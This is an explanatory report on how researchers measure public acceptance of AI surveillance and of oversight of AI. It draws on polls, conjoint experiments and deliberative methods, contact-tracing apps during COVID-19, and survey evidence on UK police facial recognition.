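# Public acceptance of AI monitoring of people and of human oversight of AI

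## The two kinds of oversight and how public acceptance is measured

Research on public acceptance of AI and oversight covers two questions. One is whether people accept AI systems that watch people, such as cameras that pick out faces in a crowd or software that scans messages. The other is whether people want someone to watch the AI systems and the companies that build them. In the UK and the US, at least, large majorities want oversight of AI, but acceptance of AI that watches people varies far more, depending on whom the system watches, who runs it and why.

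Both patterns appear in YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a poll of 1,003 US adult citizens. In the poll, 81% supported a rule requiring transparency about when and how the government uses AI to make decisions. YouGov also asked which of twenty groups it was acceptable for the government to monitor online, and 75% accepted monitoring of suspected terrorists, compared with 24% for US citizens. The oversight and monitoring results are only roughly comparable, because the monitoring question did not mention AI and transparency is about the mildest form of oversight. Within the monitoring question, the government and the activity were the same for both groups, and a suspected terrorist can also be a US citizen, so the two cases differed only in the grounds for monitoring.

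Monitoring of people is the systematic collection and analysis of data about what people do, using software that identifies, sorts or flags them. Human oversight of AI is the work of people or institutions that inspect, test, limit or stop AI systems and the firms that build them. In everyday English, "monitoring" can mean either, which makes poll headlines easy to misread. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked US adults how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety", and 78% gave a score of six or more out of ten. The question was about oversight of AI rather than monitoring of people.

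The two kinds of oversight can still overlap. Suppose a government wants to know who is training a very powerful model. From outside, an inspector can see little except a great many chips running for weeks in a data centre, often rented by a customer from a cloud company. The inspector therefore has to ask the company who its customers are and what they are running. A customer could hide a job by spreading it over several accounts, so the company has to compare accounts, including those of weather forecasters and film studios. An inspection meant to oversee an AI system thus produces records of what people do with computers. Proposals to monitor compute, meaning the chips and data centres behind AI, raise this problem directly. Sargent and colleagues describe a related idea, an international body that would keep a registry of approved operators and inspect training sites. Someone's support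 for monitoring powerful AI doesn't imply that they agree to have their own account checked.

### What counts as acceptance

In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) review 251 studies and object that researchers often treat perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust as the same thing. They reserve "acceptance" for willingness to use AI. That definition works for a chatbot but works badly for a street camera, because people walking past haven't chosen to use it. For monitoring, it is more useful to distinguish stated acceptance, which is what people tell a survey they would support or tolerate, from uptake, the share of people who install or use a system. Uptake can only be observed where people have a choice, as they do with a phone app.

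Nearly 60% of the studies in that review relied on surveys. More than a quarter dealt with the United States, and no other country was the subject of even a tenth, so "the public" in this literature is often the American public.

### The opinion survey

A survey needs a sample and a fixed list of questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) is a careful example from the UK. The institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute. They used a standing panel whose members the National Centre for Social Research had picked at random, and 3,513 of the 5,650 members they invited answered. Surveys tend to reach too few people who have low incomes, have weak digital skills or belong to ethnic minorities, so the researchers invited more people from these groups. They then weighted the answers, counting some people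 for more and others for less, so that the sample matched the UK population.

The results are percentages with a margin of error. For a random sample of n people and a share p, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is widest when opinion splits evenly. With 1,003 people, that gives about 3 points either way. YouGov reports 4 points for its poll because weighting counts some answers more than others, which makes the estimate less precise. Even the 4-point margin calls for some caution, because the formula assumes a random sample and YouGov's panel is made up of volunteers.

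The margin of error is larger for small groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted at least 380 Black respondents, but the panel had only 353 Black members, and 198 answered. The same formula gives a margin of about 7 points for them before any weighting. A difference of a few points between Black respondents and everyone else could be noise, and a difference between, say, Black men and Black women would need to be very large to be credible.

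Surveys are also poor at finding out why people hold their views. The institute asked people to choose benefits and concerns from a list that its researchers had written. It sensibly asked about benefit and concern separately, since a person can see plenty of both. A "net benefit" score, which subtracts concern from benefit, can be zero for someone who sees great benefit and great danger, or for someone who has no feelings about the matter.

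Another problem is that people answer questions about things they have barely heard of. In Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), more than half of the US adults surveyed had heard little or nothing about the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of War that prompted the poll. Yet only a fifth said they were unsure whether the government should use emergency laws to make an AI company comply. Some of the rest presumably formed an opinion on the spot and might have answered differently if the question had been worded another way.

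### The conjoint experiment

Someone who says yes to "facial recognition to catch murderers" may be reacting to the technology, to the police or to the word "murderers". A conjoint experiment is a survey designed to separate these reactions. Researchers write many versions of a proposal, varying several features at random, then show respondents the versions in pairs and ask which they prefer. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of preferences about AI regulation, 14,239 respondents each judged nine pairs, a total of 256,302 proposals.

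The usual result is the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose a proposal when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over all the combinations of those other features. In symbols, for a change from feature value A to feature value B:

effect = average over r of [P(chosen | B, r) − P(chosen | A, r)]

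where r stands for everything else in the proposal. An invented example makes this easier to follow. Suppose camera schemes differ only in purpose and in storage, and respondents prefer each scheme to its rival this often:

| Purpose of the cameras | Police delete images at once | Police keep images for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Finding murder suspects | 70% | 60% |
| Finding shoplifters | 50% | 20% |

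Switching from shoplifters to murder suspects adds 20 points if the police delete the images and 40 points if they keep them. If both storage rules appear equally often, the average effect of purpose is 30 points, which doesn't show that purpose matters twice as much when the police keep the images. Researchers who suspect such a difference can calculate the effect separately for each storage rule, as *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes, but they have to think of checking for it.

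Many papers also report marginal means. A marginal mean is how often people choose proposals that have a given feature, here 65% for murder suspects and 35% for shoplifters. The 65% is not the share of people who accept cameras for finding murder suspects, because respondents have to choose one proposal from every pair, even if they would ban both. Conjoint experiments are useful for ranking features but are a poor measure of whether a majority would accept a proposal, which is one reason to also ask respondents to rate each proposal separately.

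### Juries and Deliberative Polls

Surveys and conjoint experiments measure people's views based on what they already know, while the other two methods first give them information and time to think.

A citizens' jury is a small, diverse group of the public that hears evidence over several sessions and makes recommendations. The organisers supply a question, witnesses and a facilitator, and receive a report of what the jurors would allow, on what conditions, and why. For example, jurors might tolerate a camera in a station if the police had to delete the images by evening, and explain what they fear would happen otherwise. A tick-box survey would pick up such conditions and fears only if the researchers had already thought to list them.

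A jury of 28 cannot show what percentage of the population supports a proposal. Even if the organisers had drawn all 28 jurors by lot and 20 backed the proposal, support in the population could lie anywhere between a bare majority and more than 80%. In practice, organisers choose jurors for variety, so this calculation does not strictly apply. Jurors have also spent days on the subject, unlike most people. The organisers choose the witnesses too, so it helps to know who testified when interpreting the verdict.

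The Deliberative Poll is meant to produce survey figures that reflect considered opinion. Fishkin and Luskin, in *The Academic debate*, describe it as a survey of a random sample before and after deliberation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* gives the steps. The organisers poll the sample, then invite its members to spend a weekend in one place and send them briefing papers with arguments on each side. The participants discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators and work out questions, which they put to competing experts and politicians. They then fill in the questionnaire again, and the change between the two sets of answers is the main result.

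Opinion can shift over a weekend for reasons other than the deliberation, such as a news story, so some Deliberative Polls add a control group that answers the questions without attending. America in One Room, which brought a sample of US registered voters to Dallas in 2019, had one. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of such exercises, both groups received the briefing papers. If so, the comparison measures the effect of attending the weekend, but not the effect of reading the papers at home.

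The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab argues that ordinary polls record "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines", because no single citizen has much reason to study a policy. This criticism is fair, and a Deliberative Poll responds to it by estimating what people would think with time and balanced information. The result depends on how balanced the briefing was and on who agreed to come. It is weaker as a forecast of how the public will react when a government introduces a monitoring system, because most people will not have deliberated about it.

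### Acceptance and legitimacy

Even if all four instruments showed that most people accepted a monitoring system, whether its operator had the right to run it would be a separate question. Political philosophers distinguish two senses of "legitimacy" here, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains.

An authority has descriptive legitimacy if people believe it is rightful. The idea comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought this belief could rest on tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law, and that it holds a social order together more firmly than self-interest or habit. An authority has normative legitimacy if it is rightful, whatever people believe. Philosophers disagree about what needs justifying. For John Rawls it is the state's use of force, while for Joseph Raz it is the authority's claim to obedience. On Raz's account, the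 claim is normally justified if people act more in line with the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by judging for themselves.

If a town's police point cameras only at the streets where one minority lives, most residents may still be content with this. The police then have descriptive legitimacy among most of the town, but their normative legitimacy is very doubtful. Surveys can measure only descriptive legitimacy, and they do so imperfectly, since a person can tolerate the cameras while thinking the police had no right to install them.

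Some theorists think the split between accepted power and justified power is too sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Beetham, for whom power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, a stricter test than whether people believe it is legitimate. Jürgen Habermas objected that general theories of justification are detached from real societies, and that a record of what people believed provides no standard for judging legitimacy. If Beetham is right, the conditions people attach to monitoring are better evidence of its legitimacy than the share who approve of it, because the conditions show what they would count as a justification.

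### Contextual integrity

The same person may willingly hand over information in one setting and be furious about it in another. Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* examines this problem in public surveillance, where older theories of privacy had trouble explaining what anyone could object to. It argues that privacy means information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, rather than that information stays secret.

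*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes an information flow using five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the condition of transfer, called the transmission principle. In an example from *Privacy*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, most patients do not mind if a doctor passes their health records to another doctor, but they do mind if the doctor sells the same records to a marketing company. The sender, subject and type of information are the same in both cases. The recipient is different, and so is the transmission principle, because the records are sold rather than shared in confidence for treatment.

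Similarly, defenders of street cameras point out that anyone passing could have seen you anyway. Nissenbaum replies that a condition has changed, because you could see a passer-by looking at you but can't see who is watching through the camera.

She also reports experiments in which people read a description with a parameter missing and filled the gap in different ways. This is a problem for polls about monitoring. YouGov's question about online activity specifies the government and the group it would watch but not whether a warrant is required, so one respondent may have imagined monitoring approved by a judge and another indiscriminate surveillance. The next question in that poll was better because it included the answer that monitoring is acceptable only when the person is under investigation for a crime.

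Nissenbaum favors existing norms by default but accepts that a new flow of information can justify overriding them. She would compare the new flow with the old one by asking whose interests each serves, how each affects values such as freedom of speech, and whether each helps the setting achieve its purpose. For example, patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors, which makes medicine work worse for everyone. She concedes that norms may have become established because they suit the powerful, and hopes that asking the same three questions will reveal such cases.

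The computer scientist Anupam Datta has pressed for a sixth parameter, how the recipient uses the information, and Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded. This matters a good deal for monitoring because the other five parameters barely distinguish a police force that searches its stored images for a missing child from one that searches them for people who went to a protest.

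## Contact-tracing apps and acceptance in an emergency

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments introduced contact-tracing apps, which warned people who had recently been near someone with the virus. In several countries, researchers had surveyed the public about such an app before one was available, which let them later compare stated acceptance with uptake.

Most of these apps applied fixed rules about distance and time that programmers had written, so they were not AI in today's sense. Although their purpose was medical, they are still useful evidence about tolerance of mass monitoring, because they were meant to log the encounters of most of a population, whether or not anyone was suspected of anything. They are weaker evidence about software that interprets what people do, because they only had to estimate how close two phones had been and for how long.

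### How the apps worked

Australia's COVIDSafe, released in April 2020, was a fairly typical contact-tracing app. According to *COVID-19 Contact Tracing*, a review of the technology, users registered with a name or pseudonym, an age range, a postcode and a phone number. The app then broadcast an anonymous code over Bluetooth and changed the code every two hours. When two phones running the app stayed within 1.5 metres of each other for 15 minutes, each recorded the other's code and kept it for 21 days. A user who tested positive could agree to upload these records to a government server, and health officials would then phone the contacts.

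This was a largely centralised design, because the records of who had met whom ended up with a health authority. Apple and Google built a decentralised alternative. Suppose Anna sits beside Ben on a bus, their phones exchange codes, and she tests positive two days later. In a centralised system, Anna's phone uploads the codes it has collected, including Ben's, and the authority works out whom to warn. In a decentralised system, Anna's phone uploads only its own codes. Ben's phone regularly downloads infected users' codes, finds one it recorded on the bus and warns him. The authority never learns that they met. Zhang, Kreps and colleagues (2020) write in *Americans’ perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic* that the decentralised design protects privacy better, while supporters of the centralised one argue that it shows health authorities more about how the virus is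 spreading.

A contact-tracing app could record an encounter only if both people used it. If a share p of the population uses the app and people mix at random, it can record only about p² of all encounters, so 60% uptake covers 36% of them and 40% uptake covers 16%. Zhang and colleagues cite modelling in which an app used by 60% of the population could stop the epidemic, although lower uptake would still reduce infections. Many governments and researchers therefore wanted to know how many people would install one.

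### What people said in 2020

In *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, Altmann, Milsom and colleagues (2020) surveyed 5,995 people in France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the US between 20 March and 10 April 2020, before any of these countries had a contact-tracing app. UK respondents read that the National Health Service would develop the app, that nobody else would have access to the data, and that with enough users it would slow the epidemic "and might even stop it entirely". Across the five countries, 74.8% said they would probably or definitely install the app. Asked about a version that phone companies would install automatically and users could remove, 67.7% said they would keep it.

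These figures are probably too high as a forecast. Respondents were judging an app that worked, from an operator that kept its promises. Only 6,166 of the 10,308 people who had agreed to take part passed a check that they understood the description and went on to the main questions. Support was at least 68% in every country, including France. Yet *Early Acceptability of a Mobile App for Contact Tracing*, based on a survey of 1,003 people in France during the pandemic, classed only 19.2% as supporters of an app and 50.3% as reluctant. Even if all the supporters and everyone in between had installed one, that would be only about half the sample.

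In *Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic*, Lewandowsky, Dennis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,810 people in the UK in late March 2020 and another 1,446 in mid-April, and randomly assigned each person to one of two scenarios. In the mild scenario, people could choose to download a government app, and the government would use the data only to contact those exposed to the virus. In the severe scenario, phone companies would give the government tracking data on every mobile user, nobody could opt out, and the government could use the data to find, fine and arrest people who broke lockdown. Around 70% accepted the mild scenario, and more than 60% accepted the severe one.

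That difference is remarkably small, but the wording of the questions probably made it smaller. For the mild scenario, the researchers asked whether people "would download and use" the app, while for the severe one they asked whether the use of tracking data was acceptable. It is easier to call a policy acceptable than to commit to doing something. Even so, misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the severe result, because nearly everyone understood that the scheme gave them no control over their data. *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* reports a similar pattern in Germany, where a nearly oppressive scheme was about as acceptable as ones that met privacy standards.

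Lewandowsky and colleagues then asked people who had rejected a scenario whether a safeguard would change their minds. Some accepted it if the data would be deleted after six months, and acceptance of the severe scenario reached nearly 90% when people could opt out. Because only those who had refused were asked, these questions could raise total acceptance but not lower it. Some people may also have said yes because the researchers had just offered them a concession.

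A conjoint experiment avoids this problem because different people see different versions from the start. Zhang and colleagues ran one in the US in June 2020 with about 2,000 adults. Instead of choosing between pairs of apps, each respondent read a short news article about a single app, and those with smartphones rated how likely they were to download it from 0 to 100. The researchers varied six features, including who had developed the app, where it stored data, when it would expire and whether it tracked location. Only storage had a statistically significant effect: a decentralised app scored 5.4 points higher than a centralised one. Part of this difference may be due to the description, which presented decentralised data as better protected. An app that would expire when a vaccine arrived, or when health officials declared the pandemic over, did no better than one with no stated end.

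Because each person gave only one rating, the experiment could easily have missed effects of a few points. Some respondents also misunderstood the apps, and features they had not understood were unlikely to change their opinions. Every article made clear that the app would not identify anyone by name, but 31% of respondents thought it would send them the names of infected people they had met.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues did not vary whether the app was voluntary, but they also asked about compulsion directly, and only 36% favoured a government rule making the app compulsory for smartphone owners. About 42% said they were likely to download it, far below the level Altmann and colleagues had found in the US two or three months earlier, even though both teams recruited through the same survey company. Time may explain some of the difference, but the teams also used different descriptions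 and answer scales, so no single figure from 2020 can be treated as the level of American support.

### The COVIDSafe workshops

Design mattered much more when people had time to discuss it. In mid-2020, Degeling, Hall and colleagues held six online workshops with 43 residents of New South Wales (*Should Digital Contact Tracing Technologies be used to Control COVID-19?*, 2021). Each workshop gave participants a briefing booklet, short presentations from experts and a chance to question the experts, whereas a focus group collects the opinions people already have. The groups then debated whether the law behind COVIDSafe, which made it a crime to force anyone to use the app, gave enough protection.

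By the end, 31 of the 43 thought the protections were appropriate. Another nine wanted stronger ones, and three thought the law protected privacy too much, given the threat to life. Support depended on three features:

- Using the app was voluntary.
- The app recorded who was near whom, but not where they were.
- Only local public health staff doing contact tracing could see the data.

Participants wanted the app to stay voluntary partly for privacy and partly because some people, including some of the most vulnerable, had no suitable phone, so a compulsory app would shut them out of shops and services. Someone answering an online survey alone on a smartphone could easily miss that second argument. Asked what they would think if cases kept rising, 27 participants supported the existing law, down from 31. The number wanting less privacy protection rose from three to six, and the number wanting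 more rose from nine to ten. The prospect of a worse epidemic made some people more willing to give up privacy and others more worried about what the government might do next.

The views of these 43 Australians may not reflect those of the wider public, and the same is true of the 28 people in the UK who took part in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Confidence in a crisis?* (2020). Half of the Australian groups were also made up of people who had taken part in an earlier study of disease surveillance, although the researchers saw no sign that this changed the discussion.

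### From stated acceptance to uptake

The table compares survey results from before each app's launch with uptake afterwards. The Australian figures come from Garrett, White and colleagues (2021), in *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia*. Uptake in England and Wales comes from Exley, Boadu and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*. The French downloads come from a literature review, *Contact tracing apps for the COVID-19 pandemic*. The other two figures come from the surveys by Lewandowsky and Altmann.

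| Country | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 62–70% accepted hypothetical tracking schemes | 44% of survey respondents had downloaded COVIDSafe |
| UK | About 70% would use a voluntary app | About 50% of smartphone users in England and Wales had the NHS app |
| France | At least 68% would install an app | 1.9 million downloads in the first three weeks, about 3% of the population |

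The French figure covers a much shorter period than the others, but 460,000 people who downloaded the app had already removed it. Singapore had higher uptake than most countries. *Predicting Public Uptake of Digital Contact Tracing During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that about 40% of residents took up the TraceTogether app within six months, before the government disclosed that police could obtain the data.

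The Australian study best explains why people who approved of an app did not install it. Another 14% of respondents said they still intended to download COVIDSafe, which would have brought the total to 58%, not far below what the earlier surveys had suggested. They most often said they were weighing up the pros and cons, and by June many were waiting for others to download it first. Those who had ruled it out gave privacy as their main reason, followed by battery life, distrust of the government and doubt that the app would work.

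The threat had also receded by the time COVIDSafe came out. Australia had few new cases, and respondents rated both the danger of the virus and the benefits of tracking lower than people had in early April. A tracing app can seem less worthwhile when people feel less threatened.

Doubts about the app's effectiveness were reasonable. Degeling and colleagues report that, by August 2020, COVIDSafe had found 560 close contacts in New South Wales that human tracers had missed, two of whom had the virus. Workshop participants kept returning to the app's effectiveness, and some couldn't see the sense of the rule of 1.5 metres and 15 minutes. They also worried that people wrongly flagged as exposed might have to stop work needlessly. Officials could have answered with better data, but government agencies declined to release details of how people were using the app, partly because of the law's privacy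 provisions. Those provisions made the app more acceptable but also made it harder to show that it was worth using.

Until an update in June, COVIDSafe worked properly on iPhones only if the user left the screen unlocked with the app open. Garrett and colleagues estimate that it worked properly for about 61% of users before then. Multiplying this by the 44% of respondents who had downloaded it gives about 27% with a working app, which would cover roughly 7% of encounters by the p² rule.

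In England and Wales, more people eventually had the NHS contact-tracing app installed than supported it. Exley and colleagues surveyed a panel of smartphone users eight times, starting with 2,023 people in October 2020, two weeks after the app came out. Support fell from 56% to 29% over 15 months, while installation stayed close to 50% throughout the first year. One reason is that pubs and other venues in England had to record their visitors, and scanning a code with the app was an easy way to check in. Many people probably also left it on their phones after they had stopped caring about it. Uptake is therefore an imperfect measure of acceptance too, since people may install a monitoring system for convenience and keep it out of inertia.

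Support fell even though the app seems to have worked. Exley and colleagues cite an estimate that it prevented about a million cases and 10,000 deaths in its first year. Few users could see the infections it prevented, but they noticed when it told them to stay at home. The researchers suggest that support fell partly because people mistrusted the government's handling of the pandemic, heard reports of faulty alerts and, in the summer of 2021, received many correct but unwelcome instructions to isolate.

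### What the emergency contributed

People in the UK who felt more at risk from the virus were more willing to accept tracking, but the actual severity of the epidemic had surprisingly little effect on the high levels of acceptance in spring 2020. Altmann and colleagues found almost no relationship between support for an app and the death rate in a respondent's region. Between the two UK surveys, total deaths rose thirteenfold in less than three weeks, and acceptance hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues asked a random half of their respondents about their own experience of COVID-19 before asking about the app. This reminder made no detectable difference, perhaps because people were already thinking about the epidemic. These results suggest that once everyone knew there was an emergency, more deaths did not increase acceptance.

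The apps offered their users less than most apps do. As Lewandowsky and colleagues point out, a warning mainly helped other people, while the person who received it had to stay at home. Respondents seem to have accepted this. In the five-country survey, 53% mentioned responsibility to the community as a reason to install the app, and 68% mentioned protecting family and friends, which is still a benefit they could easily picture.

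Evidence is mixed on whether promising an end date makes people more willing to accept a contact-tracing app. In the five-country survey, 42% gave fear of government surveillance after the epidemic as a reason against the app, so a firm end date ought to help. Such a promise increased acceptance in the UK surveys but not in the US experiment. However, UK respondents heard that the government would delete the data after six months, while US respondents heard that the app would expire after an event that might be years away and that officials might have to declare. The UK method also made an effect easier to find, because only people who had refused the app answered the question. A fixed date for deleting data may well reassure people more than an open-ended promise, but no one tested the two side by side.

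Choice probably mattered most for people who distrusted the government. Trust was by far the strongest predictor of acceptance in the UK surveys. In the five-country survey, people who trusted their government completely were 26 percentage points more likely to say they would install the app than people with no trust at all, after allowing for other differences. Trust was even more strongly related to acceptance when phone companies would install the app automatically, perhaps because people who distrust the operator of a voluntary scheme can stay out of it.

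Australians were also more willing to make others use a contact-tracing app than to accept the same requirement themselves. In a June 2020 survey by Garrett and colleagues, 67% agreed that everyone arriving in Australia should have to use COVIDSafe, but only 54% were willing to download another country's app as a condition of entering that country.

### After the emergency

Acceptance began to fall well before the pandemic ended. Kowalewski, Utz and colleagues (2023) compared attitudes to five kinds of COVID-19 app in the US and Germany over the first year and a half of the pandemic in *52 Weeks Later*. People became less willing to use the apps and thought them less useful. In the German study mentioned earlier, acceptance of emergency government access to location data and medical records fell especially clearly.

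Later surveys suggest that people might accept emergency measures again, though not necessarily monitoring. The de Beaumont Foundation's *Most Americans support pandemic policies but have concerns about implementation* reports a 2024 survey of 1,017 US adults. Most said they would support policies such as mask requirements and temporary school closures in a future pandemic, particularly with clear time limits and room for personal choice. *Public Awareness, Attitudes, and Practices Toward Digital Health Surveillance in Malawi* reports high willingness to take part in digital health surveillance but low actual use, so this gap is not limited to rich countries.

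*Contextual Acceptance of COVID-19 Mitigation Mobile Apps in the United States* (Feng, Stenger and Zhang, 2024) is the most detailed study of attitudes to sharing the data the apps produced. In February 2023, three months before the US government ended its public health emergency, 674 people rated scenarios based on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, each specifying a type of data, a recipient and a purpose. Respondents found it at least somewhat acceptable to share contact-tracing results in 57.5% of scenarios, slightly less often than vaccination records or test results. This figure isn't comparable with those from 2020, because the recipients included shops, employers and airlines as well as healthcare providers.

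Who received the data affected acceptance the most, and healthcare providers were by far the most acceptable recipients. Feng and colleagues also asked whether the recipient could keep the data. Respondents accepted indefinite storage of contact-tracing results in 9.6% of scenarios, and one commented that exposure data "is not needed now in 2023". Across all three types of data, respondents were willing to share with healthcare providers in 82% of scenarios but would let them keep the data indefinitely in only 37%.

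## Police facial recognition and the effect of crime, place and trust

Most contact-tracing apps were voluntary and were introduced during a health emergency. Facial recognition is now a routine part of policing in England and Wales, and people who walk past a police camera cannot opt out as they could with most of those apps. Researchers have surveyed British opinion about it many times since 2019, and the results show how far acceptance depends on the crime, the place and trust in the police.

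### The three police uses

Police facial recognition compares a face with photographs of known people. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a set of numbers called a template, and scores from 0 to 1 how closely this template resembles those made from police photographs. Police choose a threshold, such as 0.6, and the software disregards any lower score. If they lower the threshold, they find more of the people they are looking for but also get more false positives, where the software flags the wrong person.

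*Police use of facial recognition* (2025), published by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, describes three ways the police use this software. They differ in what happens to a passer-by's face.

In retrospective facial recognition, police start with footage of a crime, perhaps from a street camera or a doorbell, and choose the face they want to identify. The software compares it with custody photographs on the Police National Database and lists the most similar ones, and a trained operator decides whether any of them match. Police have no reason to search for a bystander in the same footage, but anyone whose photograph is on the database can turn up as a false match. The database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, and the civil liberties group Liberty points out in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that they include people police arrested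 but never charged.

In live facial recognition, a camera on a van or lamppost films the street, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If there is no match, the system immediately blurs the face and deletes its biometric template, whereas American licence-plate readers store a record of every passing vehicle. If there is a possible match, an officer compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. Police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces this way in 2024.

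In officer-initiated facial recognition, an officer who has a reason to speak to someone photographs them with a phone and searches for their face in a police database. The search does not involve other people in the street. South Wales and Gwent police use this method, and the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, is testing it.

False alerts from live cameras are rare. According to POST, the Metropolitan Police's cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were false, or about three for every million faces scanned. Liberty points out that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate for each ethnic group, and an estimate would also need to account for the ethnic mix of the people scanned.

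### How wording makes the headline

The most detailed survey of British opinion is the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). The ministry is not a neutral sponsor, since it pays for facial recognition vans, and it consulted police bodies about the questionnaire. But the sample was unusually good. In January 2025, researchers invited 9,676 randomly selected people from a panel in England and Wales, and 3,920 gave usable answers. After weighting, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points.

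Overall, 64% supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it, so about a quarter took neither side. Only 25% had already heard a lot or a fair amount about the subject, and 11% had never heard of the police using facial recognition.

The Home Office then described each use in a few sentences and asked how acceptable it was. It asked separately about using live recognition to find suspects and to find vulnerable people, such as someone whose family fears for their safety. The table gives the answers as percentages, and some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

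| Police use | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | 36 | 45 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Live, for vulnerable people | 31 | 35 | 26 | 5 | 4 |
| Live, for suspects | 24 | 35 | 29 | 8 | 4 |
| Officer-initiated | 17 | 32 | 34 | 11 | 5 |

In the row on live recognition of suspects, 88% found it at least sometimes acceptable, 59% found it always or usually acceptable, and 24% found it always acceptable. The Home Office used the 88% in its news story about the survey, along with the equivalent 97% for retrospective use. A campaigner could have reported just as accurately that 72% thought live recognition of suspects was not always acceptable. The most informative figure for judging routine use is 59%, because people who answered "sometimes" may have been thinking only of a hunt for a terrorist. We can infer little from their answer about whether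 they would accept a van parked on a high street every Saturday.

Refusals were often conditional too. Of the 306 people who said live recognition of suspects was never acceptable, 54% accepted it for murder when asked about particular offences, and 30% still ruled it out for every offence.

The descriptions left out facts that might have changed people's answers. Respondents read that the camera would compare faces with "a unique list of police images", but not that the system would delete the faces of everyone not on the list, which might have reassured them. They also were not told how long the list might be. According to Liberty, every Metropolitan Police watchlist in 2025 contained between 14,919 and 16,883 people, which might have alarmed respondents who had imagined a much shorter list.

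The low acceptance of officer-initiated recognition is surprising because it involves one person whom an officer already has grounds to approach, while live recognition scans thousands of people whom nobody suspects. If people objected mainly to the number of faces scanned, live recognition would rank lower in the table. Respondents may have found it easier to imagine an officer pointing a phone at them than a camera scanning a crowd, and a third had never heard of the officer-initiated method. The description also gave no definite reason for the stop. When the researchers supplied reasons, 72% found the method always or usually acceptable for someone suspected of an offence, compared with 57% for someone who refused to give their details.

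### Crime and place

Acceptance rose with the seriousness of the crime. Respondents were most willing to accept both retrospective and live facial recognition for terrorism, murder and sexual violence, and less willing for fraud and antisocial behaviour. Even for these lesser offences, a majority accepted both.

Acceptance depended much more on place than on whether police were looking for suspects or vulnerable people. Respondents were asked to tick the locations where live facial recognition would be acceptable, and 81% chose airports, 70% train and bus stations, and 61% shopping centres and high streets. The share fell to 45% for public parks, 44% for hospitals, 38% for schools and for areas around places of worship, and 37% for residential streets.

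Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps to explain this pattern. Travellers at an airport already show their faces and passports to officials, so a camera that identifies people roughly fits the norms of the place. People walking home don't expect anyone to check who they are. The danger of crime also matters, since 79% accepted live recognition at riots. But danger can't be the whole explanation, because people also badly want protection in schools and hospitals.

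In the survey, 64% accepted live facial recognition at protests and public demonstrations. Liberty wants it banned there because people may stay away if the police can identify them. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police first used it at a protest in May 2026. Majority approval is a weak answer to Liberty's objection, because the right to protest exists partly for people whose views the majority dislikes.

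The local crime rate had an equally strong effect. For high-crime areas, 79% said live recognition was always (45%) or usually (34%) acceptable. For low-crime areas, the share was 36% (14% always, 22% usually).

Many respondents may have pictured the high-crime area as somewhere they didn't live, and so accepted cameras mainly for other people. *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, Ipsos's report on a February 2026 poll with the *Daily Mail*, provides some evidence against this. Of 970 adults in England and Wales, 54% said they would feel safer with a facial recognition van on their own high street, while 13% would feel less safe. Yet in the Home Office survey, only 23% picked feeling safer as a benefit. Ipsos asked directly about safety, whereas the Home Office gave people a list of possible benefits, and more of them picked catching criminals.

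### Trust in the police

Among people who trusted the police completely, 81% supported police use of facial recognition. Support was 72% among those who trusted the police somewhat, 46% among those who did not trust them very much and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. The most and least trusting groups had only about 300 members each, but the 51-point difference between them is far too large to be due to sampling error.

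*Public support for Live Facial Recognition and implications for COVID-19 policing* (Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford, 2020), an earlier study in London, also found that people accepted live facial recognition if they generally trusted the police to "do the right thing". Neither survey proves that trust produces support, because people who care a great deal about order may be inclined both to trust the police and to like cameras.

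Two surveys by Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray, psychologists at the universities of Lincoln and Reading, allow a rough comparison over time. Ritchie and Gray surveyed 1,107 people across the UK in 2020 and 1,001 in England and Wales in January 2026. They do not name a funder in their article, which the University of Reading republished. The share who felt comfortable with police using facial recognition to look for people on watchlists hardly changed, at 79% in 2020 and almost 80% in 2026. But the share who trusted the police to use it responsibly fell from 63% to about 55%.

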